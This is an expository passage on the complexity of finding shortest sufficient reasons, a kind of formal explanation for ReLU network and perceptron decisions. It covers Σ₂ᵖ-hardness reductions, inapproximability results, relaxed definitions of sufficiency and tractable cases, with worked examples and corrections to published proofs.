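A problem can be NP-hard and coNP-hard yet easier than the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. To prove Σ₂ᵖ-completeness, Barceló and colleagues start from a problem about logical formulas.

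### Umans's problem

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms. Each term is an AND of literals, which are variables or negated variables. An implicant of the formula is a set of literals that makes the formula true whenever all of them are true. In the problem Shortest Implicant Core, the input is a DNF formula φ, an implicant C of φ and a number k, and the question is whether some subset of C with at most k literals is still an implicant of φ. Christopher Umans proved in 2001 that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

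Barceló and colleagues use a version in which the core C is the last term of φ. This makes no difference, because adding an implicant to a formula as a term doesn't change its truth values.

The restriction to a core makes the problem harder. *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2002), a catalogue of such problems, reports that finding a shortest implicant of a DNF formula without a core is complete for a class between coNP and Σ₂ᵖ. A counting argument suggests why. Setting an implicant's literals to true leaves a formula that is true for every assignment. If this formula has n terms, at least one of them is true for at least 1/n of the assignments, so that term has at most log₂ n literals left. The shortest implicant is therefore at most log₂ n literals shorter than the shortest term, which can be read off the original formula. With a core, the short terms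 may contain variables outside it, and then they are little help in finding the answer.

Finding a shortest implicant of an arbitrary formula is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even without a core. The NeurIPS reviewer concluded that the core was unnecessary unless the aim was a result about networks of depth 2. However, an implicant can set a variable to either value, whereas a sufficient reason must agree with the input. Barceló and colleagues chose the core version because its literals also have fixed values.

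### Why the direct translation fails

The obvious reduction can fail because its input must also give values to variables outside the core, and a sufficient reason may use those. This reduction translates φ into a ReLU network, picks an input that agrees with the core, and checks whether that input has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

A formula with core variables a, b, c and d and one outside variable z shows the problem:

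φ = (a AND b AND z) OR (c AND d AND NOT z) OR (a AND b AND c AND d).

The variable z selects which pair must be 1, and the last term is the core. No three of its variables are enough. If a or b is missing, setting it to 0 and z to 1 makes φ false. If c or d is missing, setting it and z to 0 also makes φ false. The answer to Umans's problem is therefore no for k = 3.

The network gives the wrong answer whether z is 1 or 0 in the input. If z = 1, {a, b, z} is a sufficient reason with three features, and if z = 0, {c, d, z} is one.

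Barceló and colleagues illustrate the failure with a different formula, but their example does not work. The formula's terms include (x₁ AND NOT x₅) and the core (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₅), so (x₁ AND x₃) is an implicant of the size they say is impossible. Their general proof does not depend on the example.

### Copying the outside variables

The repair replaces every outside variable z with k + 1 copies, z₁, …, zₖ₊₁. Let φ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the formula φ with each outside variable replaced by its i-th copy, while the core variables stay the same in every version. The new formula is

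φ′ = φ⁽¹⁾ AND φ⁽²⁾ AND … AND φ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

The reduction translates φ′ into a network. The network's input sets the core variables to the values that make the core true and sets all the copies to 0. The core makes every φ⁽ⁱ⁾ true, so the network outputs 1.

Suppose first that some subset of the core with at most k literals is an implicant of φ. This subset contains no outside variables, so renaming those variables does not affect it. It therefore makes every φ⁽ⁱ⁾ true, and hence φ′, so it is a sufficient reason for the network's decision.

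Conversely, suppose the decision has a sufficient reason S with at most k features. The k + 1 groups of copies do not overlap, so S contains no feature from at least one group, say the i-th. Since S forces φ′ to be true, it also forces φ⁽ⁱ⁾ to be true. The only features of S that occur in φ⁽ⁱ⁾ are core variables, so these alone force φ⁽ⁱ⁾ to be true. They therefore form an implicant of φ with at most k literals.

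The new network stays small because k + 1 never needs to exceed the number of core variables. If k is at least that number, the answer is trivially yes. Two hidden layers are enough. The first has a neuron for each term of each φ⁽ⁱ⁾, which outputs 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise. The second has a neuron for each φ⁽ⁱ⁾, which computes relu(1 − s), where s is the number of true terms. This is 1 if φ⁽ⁱ⁾ is false and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 when all the neurons in the second layer output 0.

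The reduction could fail with k copies instead of k + 1. One example is the formula (NOT z) OR (x₁ AND … AND xₖ₊₁), whose core is the second term. No set of k core variables is enough to force the formula to be true, but fixing all k copies of z at 0 would give a sufficient reason with k features.

### Checking the repair by hand

For the formula with the selector z and k = 3, the repair makes four copies of z, so the network has eight features. The table gives the network's output for every input.

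| a AND b | c AND d | Output of the repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 only if z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ are all 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 only if z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ are all 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input has a = b = c = d = 1 and all four copies at 0. Any set of three features leaves at least one core variable and at least one copy free. If a or b is free, we set it to 0 and a free copy to 1. The copies are then not all 0, so the output is 0. If c or d is free, we set it to 0 and leave everything else unchanged. The copies are then not all 1, so the output is also 0. So none of the 56 sets of three features is a sufficient reason, which agrees with the answer to Umans's problem. The shortest sufficient reason is {a, b, c, d}. The set {c, d, z}, which caused the problem earlier, has become the six-feature set {c, d, z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄}.

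### A direct route from "there is, for every"

The proof above takes the hardness of Umans's problem as given. A direct reduction shows how the choice of a few features can express any statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, ...". The reduction adapts an idea from *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Reductions to SAT* (de Haan and Szeider, 2014), which is to encode a choice as the set of variables that have the value 1.

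Let F(x, y) be a formula in which x stands for m variables x₁, …, xₘ and y for a second group of variables. Deciding whether some x makes F true for every y is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The network's features are the variables in y and, for each xᵢ, a feature pᵢ that stands for xᵢ = 1 and a feature qᵢ that stands for xᵢ = 0. Let w be the number of p's and q's that equal 1. The network outputs 1 if w > m and 0 if w < m. If w = m, it outputs 1 exactly when each pair (pᵢ, qᵢ) contains a single 1 and F is true for the given y and the x that the pairs describe.

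The input sets all the p's and q's to 1 and all of y to 0, so w = 2m and the output is 1. Consider a sufficient reason with at most m features. If it contained fewer than m p's and q's, setting the others to 0 would make w < m and the output 0. It must therefore consist of exactly m p's and q's, leaving all of y free. Setting the other p's and q's to 0 gives w = m, and the output is then 1 for every y only if the reason contains one feature from each pair and F is true for every y. Every other completion has w > m, so the output is 1. Such a sufficient reason therefore exists exactly when some x makes F true for every y.

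For example, let F be x OR y, with one variable of each kind. Then {p} is a sufficient reason, because x = 1 makes F true for both values of y. The set {q} is not, because p = 0, q = 1 and y = 0 make F false.

### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason with only n sufficiency checks. It starts with all n features and tries removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set is still sufficient. One pass is enough because a feature that cannot be removed when it is checked still cannot be removed after the set shrinks.

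The result can be far from shortest. The four-feature example extends to n features:

x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND … AND xₙ)

At the all-ones input, {x₁} is again the shortest sufficient reason, but an algorithm that tries removing x₁ first will drop it and return the other n − 1 features. With 1,000 features, that explanation is 999 times as long as necessary.

For this function, only the orders that begin with x₁ are bad, so the algorithm would almost certainly find {x₁} with a random order. For other functions, most orders are bad. Suppose a function of 100 features is 1 when x₁ = 1 or when at least 10 of the other 99 features are 1. At the all-ones input, the algorithm drops x₁ if at least 10 other features are left when it tries x₁. It keeps x₁ only if x₁ is among the last 10 features in the order. With a random order, it therefore returns 10 features with probability 90 percent and the single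 feature x₁ with probability 10 percent. Perceptrons can compute both of these functions, so deletion can miss short reasons even for perceptrons, where other methods easily find a shortest one.

A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula is satisfiable, can carry out each sufficiency check by searching for a completion with the opposite decision. The three tasks compare as follows:

| Task | Complexity | Calls to a SAT solver |
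|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | coNP-complete | 1 |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient reason | polynomial time, given a SAT solver's answers | at most n |
| Decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | more than any polynomial number, under standard assumptions |

### Approximately shortest reasons

Even approximating the shortest length is hard. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) defines approximating a minimum within a factor r as Σ₂ᵖ-hard if it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to distinguish cases with a solution of size at most k from cases in which every solution is larger than rk. The paper reports that Shortest Implicant Core is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within a factor n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0, where n is the number of literals in the formula, counting repetitions. This follows from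 a 1999 proof by Umans and later improvements to one of its ingredients. Returning the whole core gives a solution within a factor n of any non-empty solution, so the result leaves almost no room for a better guarantee.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) transfer this result to ReLU networks in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They prove that approximating the size of a shortest "robust" sufficient reason within a factor n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for every ε > 0, where n is now the number of input features. Fixing the features in a robust sufficient reason keeps the decision the same however the other features change, either without limit or within a given distance of the input. For Boolean inputs with no distance limit, this is the ordinary sufficient reason.

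The copies lower the exponent from 1 to 1/2. A formula of size n can lead to a network with about n² features. An algorithm that came within a factor N^(1/2−ε) on a network with N ≤ n² features would therefore come within a factor (n²)^(1/2−ε) = n^(1−2ε) on the formula, and approximating the formula problem that closely is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

The published argument needs one correction. It makes k + 1 copies, which is enough to rule out reasons with at most k features, but an approximate solution may have more than k features and could then fix every copy. For example, in (NOT z) OR (x₁ AND … AND xₘ) with k = 1, there are two copies of z, so the network has a sufficient reason with two features, while the formula's shortest implicant within the core has m literals. Making one more copy than the core has literals corrects this. Any reason no larger than the core then includes no feature from some group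 of copies, and the core can replace any larger reason. The number of features is still at most n², so the theorem still holds.

Copying also uses more features than necessary. The network can instead compute each outside variable as the parity of a subset of new features, with the subsets given by a suitable linear error-correcting code. If the code's distance exceeds the size m of the core, then fixing any m of the new features still leaves every combination of values of the outside variables possible. With good codes, the number of new features grows only in proportion to n. The same argument then shows that approximating the shortest sufficient reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. This factor is nearly the worst possible, since the set of all features is at most n times as large as any non-empty reason.

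A simpler construction gives the same limit for ordinary polynomial-time algorithms, assuming P ≠ NP. Let F be a formula with m variables that is true when they are all 0. The construction makes M separate copies of these variables, y¹, …, yᴹ, and adds one feature t:

t AND F(y¹) AND F(y²) AND … AND F(yᴹ).

The input sets t = 1 and every other feature to 0, so the output is 1. If F is a tautology, {t} is a sufficient reason. If it is not, every sufficient reason must contain t and at least one feature from each copy of F, because if a copy's features were all free, they could be set to make that copy false. So the shortest sufficient reason has either one feature or at least M + 1. With M = m⁹, the network has n = m¹⁰ + 1 features, and an algorithm that always found a sufficient reason within a factor n^0.9 of the shortest length could be used to decide whether F is a tautology. Setting M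 to a larger power of m brings the exponent as close to 1 as desired.

This argument leaves open whether an algorithm with access to a SAT solver could do better, since it could check directly whether F is a tautology. The Σ₂ᵖ-hardness results show that no polynomial-time algorithm, even with polynomially many SAT calls, can guarantee a factor of n^(1/2−ε) on all networks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that beyond some level further alternations of "there is" and "for every" add no power. This limit applies to the deletion algorithm with any rule for choosing its order that needs only polynomial time and polynomially many SAT calls.

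The theorem by Bassan and colleagues also states that approximating the shortest reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for two weaker definitions. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision with high probability. A baseline sufficient reason only has to preserve it when the other features take their values from one chosen reference input, the baseline. Their proof for baseline reasons starts from the problem of finding a graph's largest clique, meaning its largest set of vertices that are all joined to each other. But the size of the reason is the number of vertices outside the clique, and a simple algorithm can approximate the smallest such number within a factor of 2.

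The claim is still true. Suppose the input is all ones, the baseline is all zeros, and the two get different decisions. Then the shortest baseline reason has as many features as the minimum change at the baseline. The padding argument for minimum change therefore applies, and adding a large enough polynomial number of features gives the factor n^(1−ε).

### What the extra level means for solvers

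Many practical methods for NP-complete problems translate the problem into a formula and run a SAT solver on it. Σ₂ᵖ-completeness rules out a polynomial-time translation of this kind unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. De Haan and Szeider explain that polynomially many solver calls are not enough either, even if each call can depend on earlier answers.

A translation does exist if it is allowed to be exponentially large. It has one yes/no variable per feature, indicating whether the feature belongs to S. For every input y with the opposite decision to x, a constraint requires S to contain at least one of the features on which x and y differ. A final constraint limits S to at most k features. There can be nearly 2ⁿ constraints, which is about a billion for 30 features.

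A program can generate these constraints as needed. It finds a smallest set that satisfies the constraints found so far and calls a solver to check whether the set is sufficient. If the set is not sufficient, the solver returns a completion with the opposite decision, which adds a new constraint. The first set that passes the check is a shortest sufficient reason, because every sufficient reason satisfies all the constraints.

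On the function x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) at (1,1,1,1), the program might proceed as follows:

| Proposed set | Completion with output 0 | New constraint: S contains at least one of |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | (0,0,0,0) | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ |
| {x₂} | (0,1,0,0) | x₁, x₃, x₄ |
| {x₃} | (0,0,1,0) | x₁, x₂, x₄ |
| {x₁} | none | – |

Four checks are enough here, but no polynomial bounds the number of rounds for all networks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Each round consists of two tasks that a SAT solver can handle, so if such a bound existed, polynomially many SAT calls would solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

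Looking only for very short reasons is of limited help. For a fixed k, a program can combine the checks of all sets of k features into one formula, with separate variables for each set, that is satisfiable exactly when none of the sets is a sufficient reason. With 1,000 features and k = 3, this formula contains about 166 million copies of the network. De Haan and Szeider give evidence that Shortest Implicant Core has no translation into a satisfiability formula whose size may grow steeply with k but grows only as a fixed power of the number of features. They prove that, with k as the parameter, the problem is complete for a class of problems. Such a translation for any complete problem in the class would give one for every problem in it, and nobody has found one. The reduction by Barceló and colleagues leaves k unchanged, so the same evidence applies to ReLU networks.

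## Complexity of other definitions of sufficiency

A sufficient reason has to fix the decision for every setting of the other features, including combinations that never occur in practice. A single such combination can disqualify a set of features, so the reasons that remain may be too long to be useful. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing a small patch of an image can often flip a classifier's decision, so a sufficient reason must cover much of the image even if the object in it is small. Researchers have proposed several weaker requirements. Some make short reasons easier to find, others leave the complexity unchanged, and one raises it.

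### Counting completions

Let p(S) be the share of completions of S that get the same decision as the input x. This is also the probability that the decision stays the same if a fair coin flip sets each feature outside S. A set is a strict sufficient reason exactly when p(S) = 1. For the four-feature network, which computes x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄), the shares at (1,1,1,1) include the following:

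| Fixed features | Completions | Completions with output 1 | p(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 9 | 9/16 |
| x₂ | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| x₂, x₃ | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ | 8 | 8 | 1 |

When x₂ = 1, four of the eight completions have x₁ = 1 and therefore output 1. Of the other four, only (0,1,1,1) does.

Computing p(S) means counting completions. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the proofs a polynomial-time checker accepts, such as counting the inputs that satisfy a formula. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) lists completion counting as #P-complete for ReLU networks and even for perceptrons.

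Checking strict sufficiency is easy for perceptrons, because a program only has to test the completion in which every free feature takes the value that pushes the weighted sum furthest towards the other decision. Counting is harder because it depends on exactly which sums reach the threshold. Let w₁, …, wₙ and t be positive whole numbers. The number of inputs with w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t, minus the number with w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t + 1, is the number of inputs whose sum is exactly t. Two perceptron counts therefore give the number of solutions to a subset-sum problem, which is #P-complete to compute. The argument needs weights with many digits, because if the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tabulate how many inputs produce each possible sum.

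Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to exact counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a set S is δ-sufficient if p(S) ≥ δ. In the example, {x₂} is δ-sufficient for δ = 0.6 but not for δ = 0.7.

Deciding whether p(S) ≥ δ for a given set S is complete for the class PP. A problem is in PP if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers yes with probability above 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is yes. This probability may be only slightly above 1/2, so running the algorithm a reasonable number of times may not reveal the answer.

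Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for Boolean circuits, for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. NP^PP is the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic polynomial time with an oracle for PP. The result carries over to ReLU networks because they can simulate Boolean circuits. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ, the class of the strict problem. Allowing a few exceptions therefore makes the problem harder in the worst case, unless NP^PP equals Σ₂ᵖ.

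Their hardness proof reduces from an NP^PP-complete problem: given a formula F(u, r), where u and r are groups of variables, decide whether some assignment to u makes F true for more than half of all assignments to r. A sufficient reason can only fix variables to their values in the given input, so fixing uᵢ can't represent both possible choices for it. The reduction therefore adds a variable vᵢ for each uᵢ and uses an input with uᵢ = 0 and vᵢ = 1. Fixing uᵢ represents choosing 0 for uᵢ in F, and fixing vᵢ represents choosing 1.

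The new function equals F(u, r) when u = v. When u and v differ, it equals F(u, r) if a new feature t is 0, and the opposite if t is 1. Since t is equally likely to be 0 or 1, exactly half of the completions with u ≠ v give the output 1, so only completions with u = v can move the overall share of 1s away from 1/2. Fixing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves no completions with u = v, so the share is exactly 1/2.

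Two more steps complete the proof. The first makes it useless to choose the k features from outside the twins. The second changes the threshold from "more than half" to "at least δ" by combining the function with extra features whose 1s form a suitable pattern with a suitable probability.

### Leaving a gap

Checking a single set is hard because p(S) can be extremely close to δ, but such cases rarely matter to anyone who wants an explanation. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define a version of the problem with a gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of at most k features has p(S) ≥ δ, and no if every such set has p(S) < δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

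Sampling is now enough to check a set. The algorithm runs the network on 2 ln 3/γ² random completions, rounded up, and accepts the set if the fraction that give the original decision is at least δ − γ/2. The probability of error is at most 1/3, and repeating the algorithm can make it as small as desired. For γ = 0.1, the algorithm runs the network 220 times, regardless of the number of features.

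The gap moves the problem from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a bounded probability of error. Most complexity theorists believe that BPP = P, which would make NP^BPP equal to NP. This version is therefore probably easier than the strict one, although choosing the set remains NP-hard.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the length of a shortest probabilistic reason to within a factor of n^(1−ε), even with a gap. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved this in an earlier version of their paper, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. Their proof takes a formula F, replaces each variable with the AND of q copies, and adds M extra features. The network outputs 1 if the resulting formula is true or if all the extra features are 1. The input to be explained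 is all ones.

Suppose F has 100 variables and δ = 0.9. With q = 10, the AND of ten random copies is 1 with probability only 1/1,024. If F is satisfiable, fixing all copies of the variables that are 1 in a satisfying assignment takes at most 1,000 features. The other variables are then all 0 with probability at least 1 − 100/1,024, which is more than 0.9, so this set is δ-sufficient. If F is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 only when every extra feature is 1. A set that leaves any extra feature free has p(S) ≤ 1/2, so with a gap of γ = 0.3, every acceptable set has at least M features. Since M can be any polynomial in the size of F, a good approximation could be used to decide whether F is satisfiable.

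Explanation methods such as Anchors already work with probabilities. Anchors samples inputs near the one it explains and looks for conditions that usually preserve the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their hardness results extend to Anchors for many ways of sampling.

### When adding a feature makes a reason worse

Adding features to a strict sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient, but a superset of a δ-sufficient set need not be δ-sufficient. For example, the four-feature network outputs 1 at (0,1,1,1) and on 9/16 of all inputs. Fixing x₁ = 0 leaves eight completions, and only (0,1,1,1) gets the output 1, so the share falls to 1/8. The empty set is therefore δ-sufficient for δ = 1/2, but {x₁} is not.

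This breaks the deletion algorithm. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example with three features, in which the output is 0 when exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise. At (1,1,1), the shares are:

| Number of fixed features | p(S) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5/8 |

For δ = 5/8, the algorithm cannot drop any single feature, so it returns all three. But the empty set is also δ-sufficient. To find it, the algorithm would have to try dropping several features at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with n.

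Choosing the order of deletions carefully does not fix the problem in general. The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons, even for decision trees. However, deletion finds a subset-minimal strict reason for any decision tree in polynomial time.

### Comparison with one baseline input

A set S is a baseline sufficient reason if the decision stays the same when all other features take their values from a reference input z, such as a blank image. Checking a set takes a single run of the network.

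The only remaining difficulty is choosing the set. Bassan and colleagues proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding a shortest baseline reason for a ReLU network is NP-complete. For Boolean inputs, hardness also follows from the vertex cover network, which outputs 1 when the chosen vertices cover every edge. With an all-ones input and an all-zeros baseline, the baseline reasons are exactly the vertex covers.

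Deletion also fails for baseline reasons. Let F be a formula that is false on the all-zeros and all-ones inputs, and let the network output 1 if F is true or if all features are 1. The input is again all ones and the baseline all zeros. If F is unsatisfiable, the full set is the only baseline reason. If F is satisfiable, the features that equal 1 in a satisfying assignment form a smaller baseline reason, so the full set is not subset-minimal. An algorithm that always found a subset-minimal baseline reason would therefore decide whether F is satisfiable.

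Checking a baseline reason takes little computation, but whether a set qualifies depends on the choice of z. The four-feature network outputs 1 on both the input (0,1,1,1) and the baseline z = (1,0,0,0), so the empty set is a baseline reason for that input, even though different parts of the formula produce the two outputs.

### Changes within a limited distance

Another option is to ignore inputs far from x. For Boolean features, a set S is sufficient within distance r if the decision stays the same whenever at most r features outside S change. Such a set stays sufficient when features are added to it, so the deletion algorithm works.

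The complexity depends on r. If r may be as large as n, the definition includes strict sufficiency, and finding a shortest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Bassan and colleagues proved the same result for real-valued inputs. They guess which ReLUs are active, as Sälzer and Lange did for reachability.

A small, fixed r makes the problem easier, because a program can try all changes of at most r features in polynomial time. For r = 1, the shortest reason consists of exactly the features that each flip the decision when changed alone, so n + 1 runs of the network are enough to find it. For every fixed r ≥ 2, the problem is NP-complete. Hardness follows from the earlier network whose sufficient reasons at the all-zeros input are the vertex covers of a graph. Changing the two endpoints of an uncovered edge flips that network's decision, so its sufficient reasons stay the same when at most r ≥ 2 features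 may change.

In the four-feature network at (1,1,1,1), changing any one feature does not flip the decision, so the empty set is sufficient within distance 1. Within distance 2, the subset-minimal reasons are already the same as the strict ones, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

### Realistic inputs

A distance limit may still admit impossible inputs, such as an applicant with a master's degree and no bachelor's degree. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) excludes these with a second classifier π, which outputs 1 on realistic inputs and 0 on others. A set S is then sufficient if every completion y with π(y) = 1 gets the same decision as x.

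Suppose that in the four-feature network x₁ stands for a bachelor's degree and x₂ for a master's degree, and that realistic inputs never have x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0. Then {x₂} is a sufficient reason at (1,1,1,1), because every realistic completion also has x₁ = 1. Without the restriction, fixing x₂ preserves the decision in only 5/8 of completions.

Finding a shortest set that is sufficient among realistic inputs is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the decision and π both come from ReLU networks. This is because one can build a combined network that outputs 1 if π(y) = 0 or if y gets the same decision as x. A set is sufficient among realistic inputs exactly when it is a strict sufficient reason for the combined network's decision at x.

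The restriction can make the problem much harder for simpler classifiers. Finding a shortest strict reason for a perceptron takes only polynomial time, but the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete when π is a ReLU network, because explaining a perceptron can then be as hard as explaining any network g. Let the perceptron output 1 only on x, and let π accept x and every input y with g(y) ≠ g(x). A set S is then sufficient for the perceptron exactly when x is its only realistic completion, which means that no completion changes g's decision.

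The minimum-change problem is easy for a perceptron alone, but it becomes NP-complete even when π is just another perceptron. Let x be all zeros, let the classifier output 1 when w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ ≥ t, and let π accept y when the same sum is at most t. A realistic input with the opposite decision from x must then have a sum of exactly t. Amir and colleagues use this idea to prove NP-completeness.

In practice, π is usually a learned model that only approximates what is realistic. If it wrongly rejects an input that would have changed the decision, the explanation's guarantee does not cover that input.

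### The same features for every input

Each of the definitions so far explains a single decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan and colleagues also study global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that are sufficient for every input. If two inputs have the same values for the features in such a set, they get the same decision.

A global sufficient reason must contain every feature whose change alone flips the decision on some input. The set of all such features is itself a global sufficient reason, because changing the other features one by one never changes the decision. This set is therefore the only subset-minimal global reason, and also the shortest. By contrast, a single decision can have exponentially many subset-minimal reasons.

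This uniqueness lowers the complexity for ReLU networks from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete. If the shortest global reason has more than k features, one can prove this by listing k + 1 features and, for each, an input on which changing that feature flips the decision.

For perceptrons, by contrast, finding a shortest reason for one decision takes polynomial time, but the global problem is coNP-complete. Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + z ≥ t + 1, where the weights and t are whole numbers and z is another feature. Then z matters only if some choice of the other features makes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ equal t, and checking whether such a choice exists is again the subset-sum problem.

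Global reasons are easier to find for networks partly because they are less informative. A global reason can leave out a feature only if the network's decisions never depend on it. In the four-feature network, every feature matters for some input, so the only global reason is the full set.

### Conditions that guarantee a class

In *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro use the same term for a different notion. Their reasons are conditions that guarantee a certain class for every input that meets them. A condition can require a feature to have a given value, or two features to be equal or different. In their example, a bank approves a loan whenever the applicant has stable employment and the features "existing debt" and "good credit history" are equal, meaning that the applicant has both or neither.

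For ReLU networks, checking such a condition is coNP-complete. The most informative conditions cover as many inputs as possible. A condition is subset-maximal if no valid condition covers all the same inputs and more. Checking whether a condition is subset-maximal is Π₂ᵖ-complete. For ordinary sufficient reasons, the corresponding check takes at most n + 1 sufficiency checks.

The difference in complexity comes from equalities between features. Suppose a condition requires s = 0 and xᵢ = 0 for m features x₁, …, xₘ. One can weaken it by dropping s = 0 and, for each i, either keeping xᵢ = 0 or replacing it with xᵢ = s. The new condition still makes every xᵢ equal to 0 when s = 0, but when s = 1 it makes each xᵢ equal to 0 or 1, depending on the choice for that i. There are 2ᵐ such conditions, one for each assignment of x₁, …, xₘ. Calautti and colleagues use them to encode whether some x makes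 a formula true for every y.

For ReLU networks, checking whether a condition covers the largest possible number of inputs is in Π₂ᵖ and is NP-hard and coNP-hard, but its exact complexity is left open. For perceptrons, both this check and the check that a condition is valid need only logarithmic memory, and therefore polynomial time. Equal features act like a single feature with their combined weight, so the program again only has to test the worst case.

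### Which properties make a definition tractable

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al.) describes most of these definitions with a value v(S) between 0 and 1. The task is always to find a small feature set S with v(S) ≥ δ. For a single decision, v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features outside S vary according to some distribution. The global version averages this probability over all inputs.

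Their main property is monotonicity, which means that adding a feature never lowers v(S). If v is monotone, deletion always ends with a subset-minimal set. The value for a single decision is not monotone, as the examples above show, but the global value is.

When the features are independent coin flips, the global value is the probability that two random inputs that agree on S get the same output. If a fraction q of the completions gets output 1, this probability is q² + (1 − q)². Fixing another feature splits the completions into two halves, whose fractions average to q. Because q² + (1 − q)² is convex, its average over the two halves is at least its value before the split. In the four-feature network, fixing x₁ raises the global value from about 0.51 to 0.89, even though it lowers the value at (0,1,1,1) from 9/16 to 1/8.

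Monotonicity helps only if a program can compute v(S). Computing the global value over all Boolean inputs is also #P-hard for ReLU networks, so Bassan and colleagues replace the full input space with a fixed dataset. A program can then compute the global value by running the network on the data points, and deletion finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for any network.

The value function v is supermodular if the gain from adding a feature to S never shrinks as S grows, and submodular if the gain never grows. When the features are independent, the global value for sufficient reasons is supermodular, and the corresponding value for contrastive reasons, which measures how often changing the features in S flips the decision, is submodular. These properties give guarantees for a greedy algorithm that adds one feature at a time. For contrastive reasons, its result is worse than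 the optimum by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of data points. For sufficient reasons, the guarantee has an extra term that depends on how strongly the features interact.

Even with a dataset, finding a subset-minimal reason for a single decision of a neural network is NP-hard. With just one data point, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation of the shortest length unless P = NP. For sufficient reasons, "bounded" can only mean a factor that does not grow with n, since the full set of features is at most n times as long as any non-empty reason. If the data point supplies the values of the features outside S, the one-point case is the baseline definition.

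The efficient global algorithm also gives a limited guarantee, because it covers only the data points. If no two data points share the same values on a set of features, the global value of that set is 1 whatever the network computes, since each point matches only itself.

### Effect of each relaxation

For ReLU networks with Boolean inputs, the definitions compare as follows:

| Requirement | Checking one set | Deciding whether a set of at most k features exists |
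|---|---|---|
| Every completion (strict) | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Share of completions at least δ, for fixed δ < 1 | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| The same with a gap γ | sampling is enough | NP-hard, in NP^BPP |
| One baseline input | one run of the network | NP-complete |
| Distance at most r, with r part of the question | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Distance at most r, for fixed r ≥ 2 | polynomial time | NP-complete |
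| Every realistic completion | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Sufficient for every input (global) | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Using a baseline, a fixed small distance or a probability gap lowers the complexity because each set becomes easy to check. The problem remains NP-hard because there are exponentially many sets to choose from. Global reasons also lower the complexity, because only one set can be the answer. Restricting the completions to realistic inputs, or to a distance that may grow with n, leaves the complexity unchanged. An exact probability threshold raises it, because checking a set then requires comparing the number of good completions with an exact limit, whereas a single bad completion rules out a strict reason.

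## Networks for which the questions are easy

Finding a shortest sufficient reason is hard because there are exponentially many sets to check, and checking a single set can mean searching through exponentially many completions. Some classes of networks avoid one of these difficulties, and perceptrons avoid both.

### Perceptrons

Barceló and colleagues answer both questions for perceptrons by ranking the features. Suppose the perceptron outputs 1 at x, so its sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b is at least 0. The support sᵢ of feature i is the amount by which flipping it lowers z, which is wᵢ if xᵢ = 1 and −wᵢ if xᵢ = 0.

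Their example has weights (3, −5, −2). With bias 0 and input (1,0,1), the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is 1.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| x₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x₃ | −2 | 1 | −2 |

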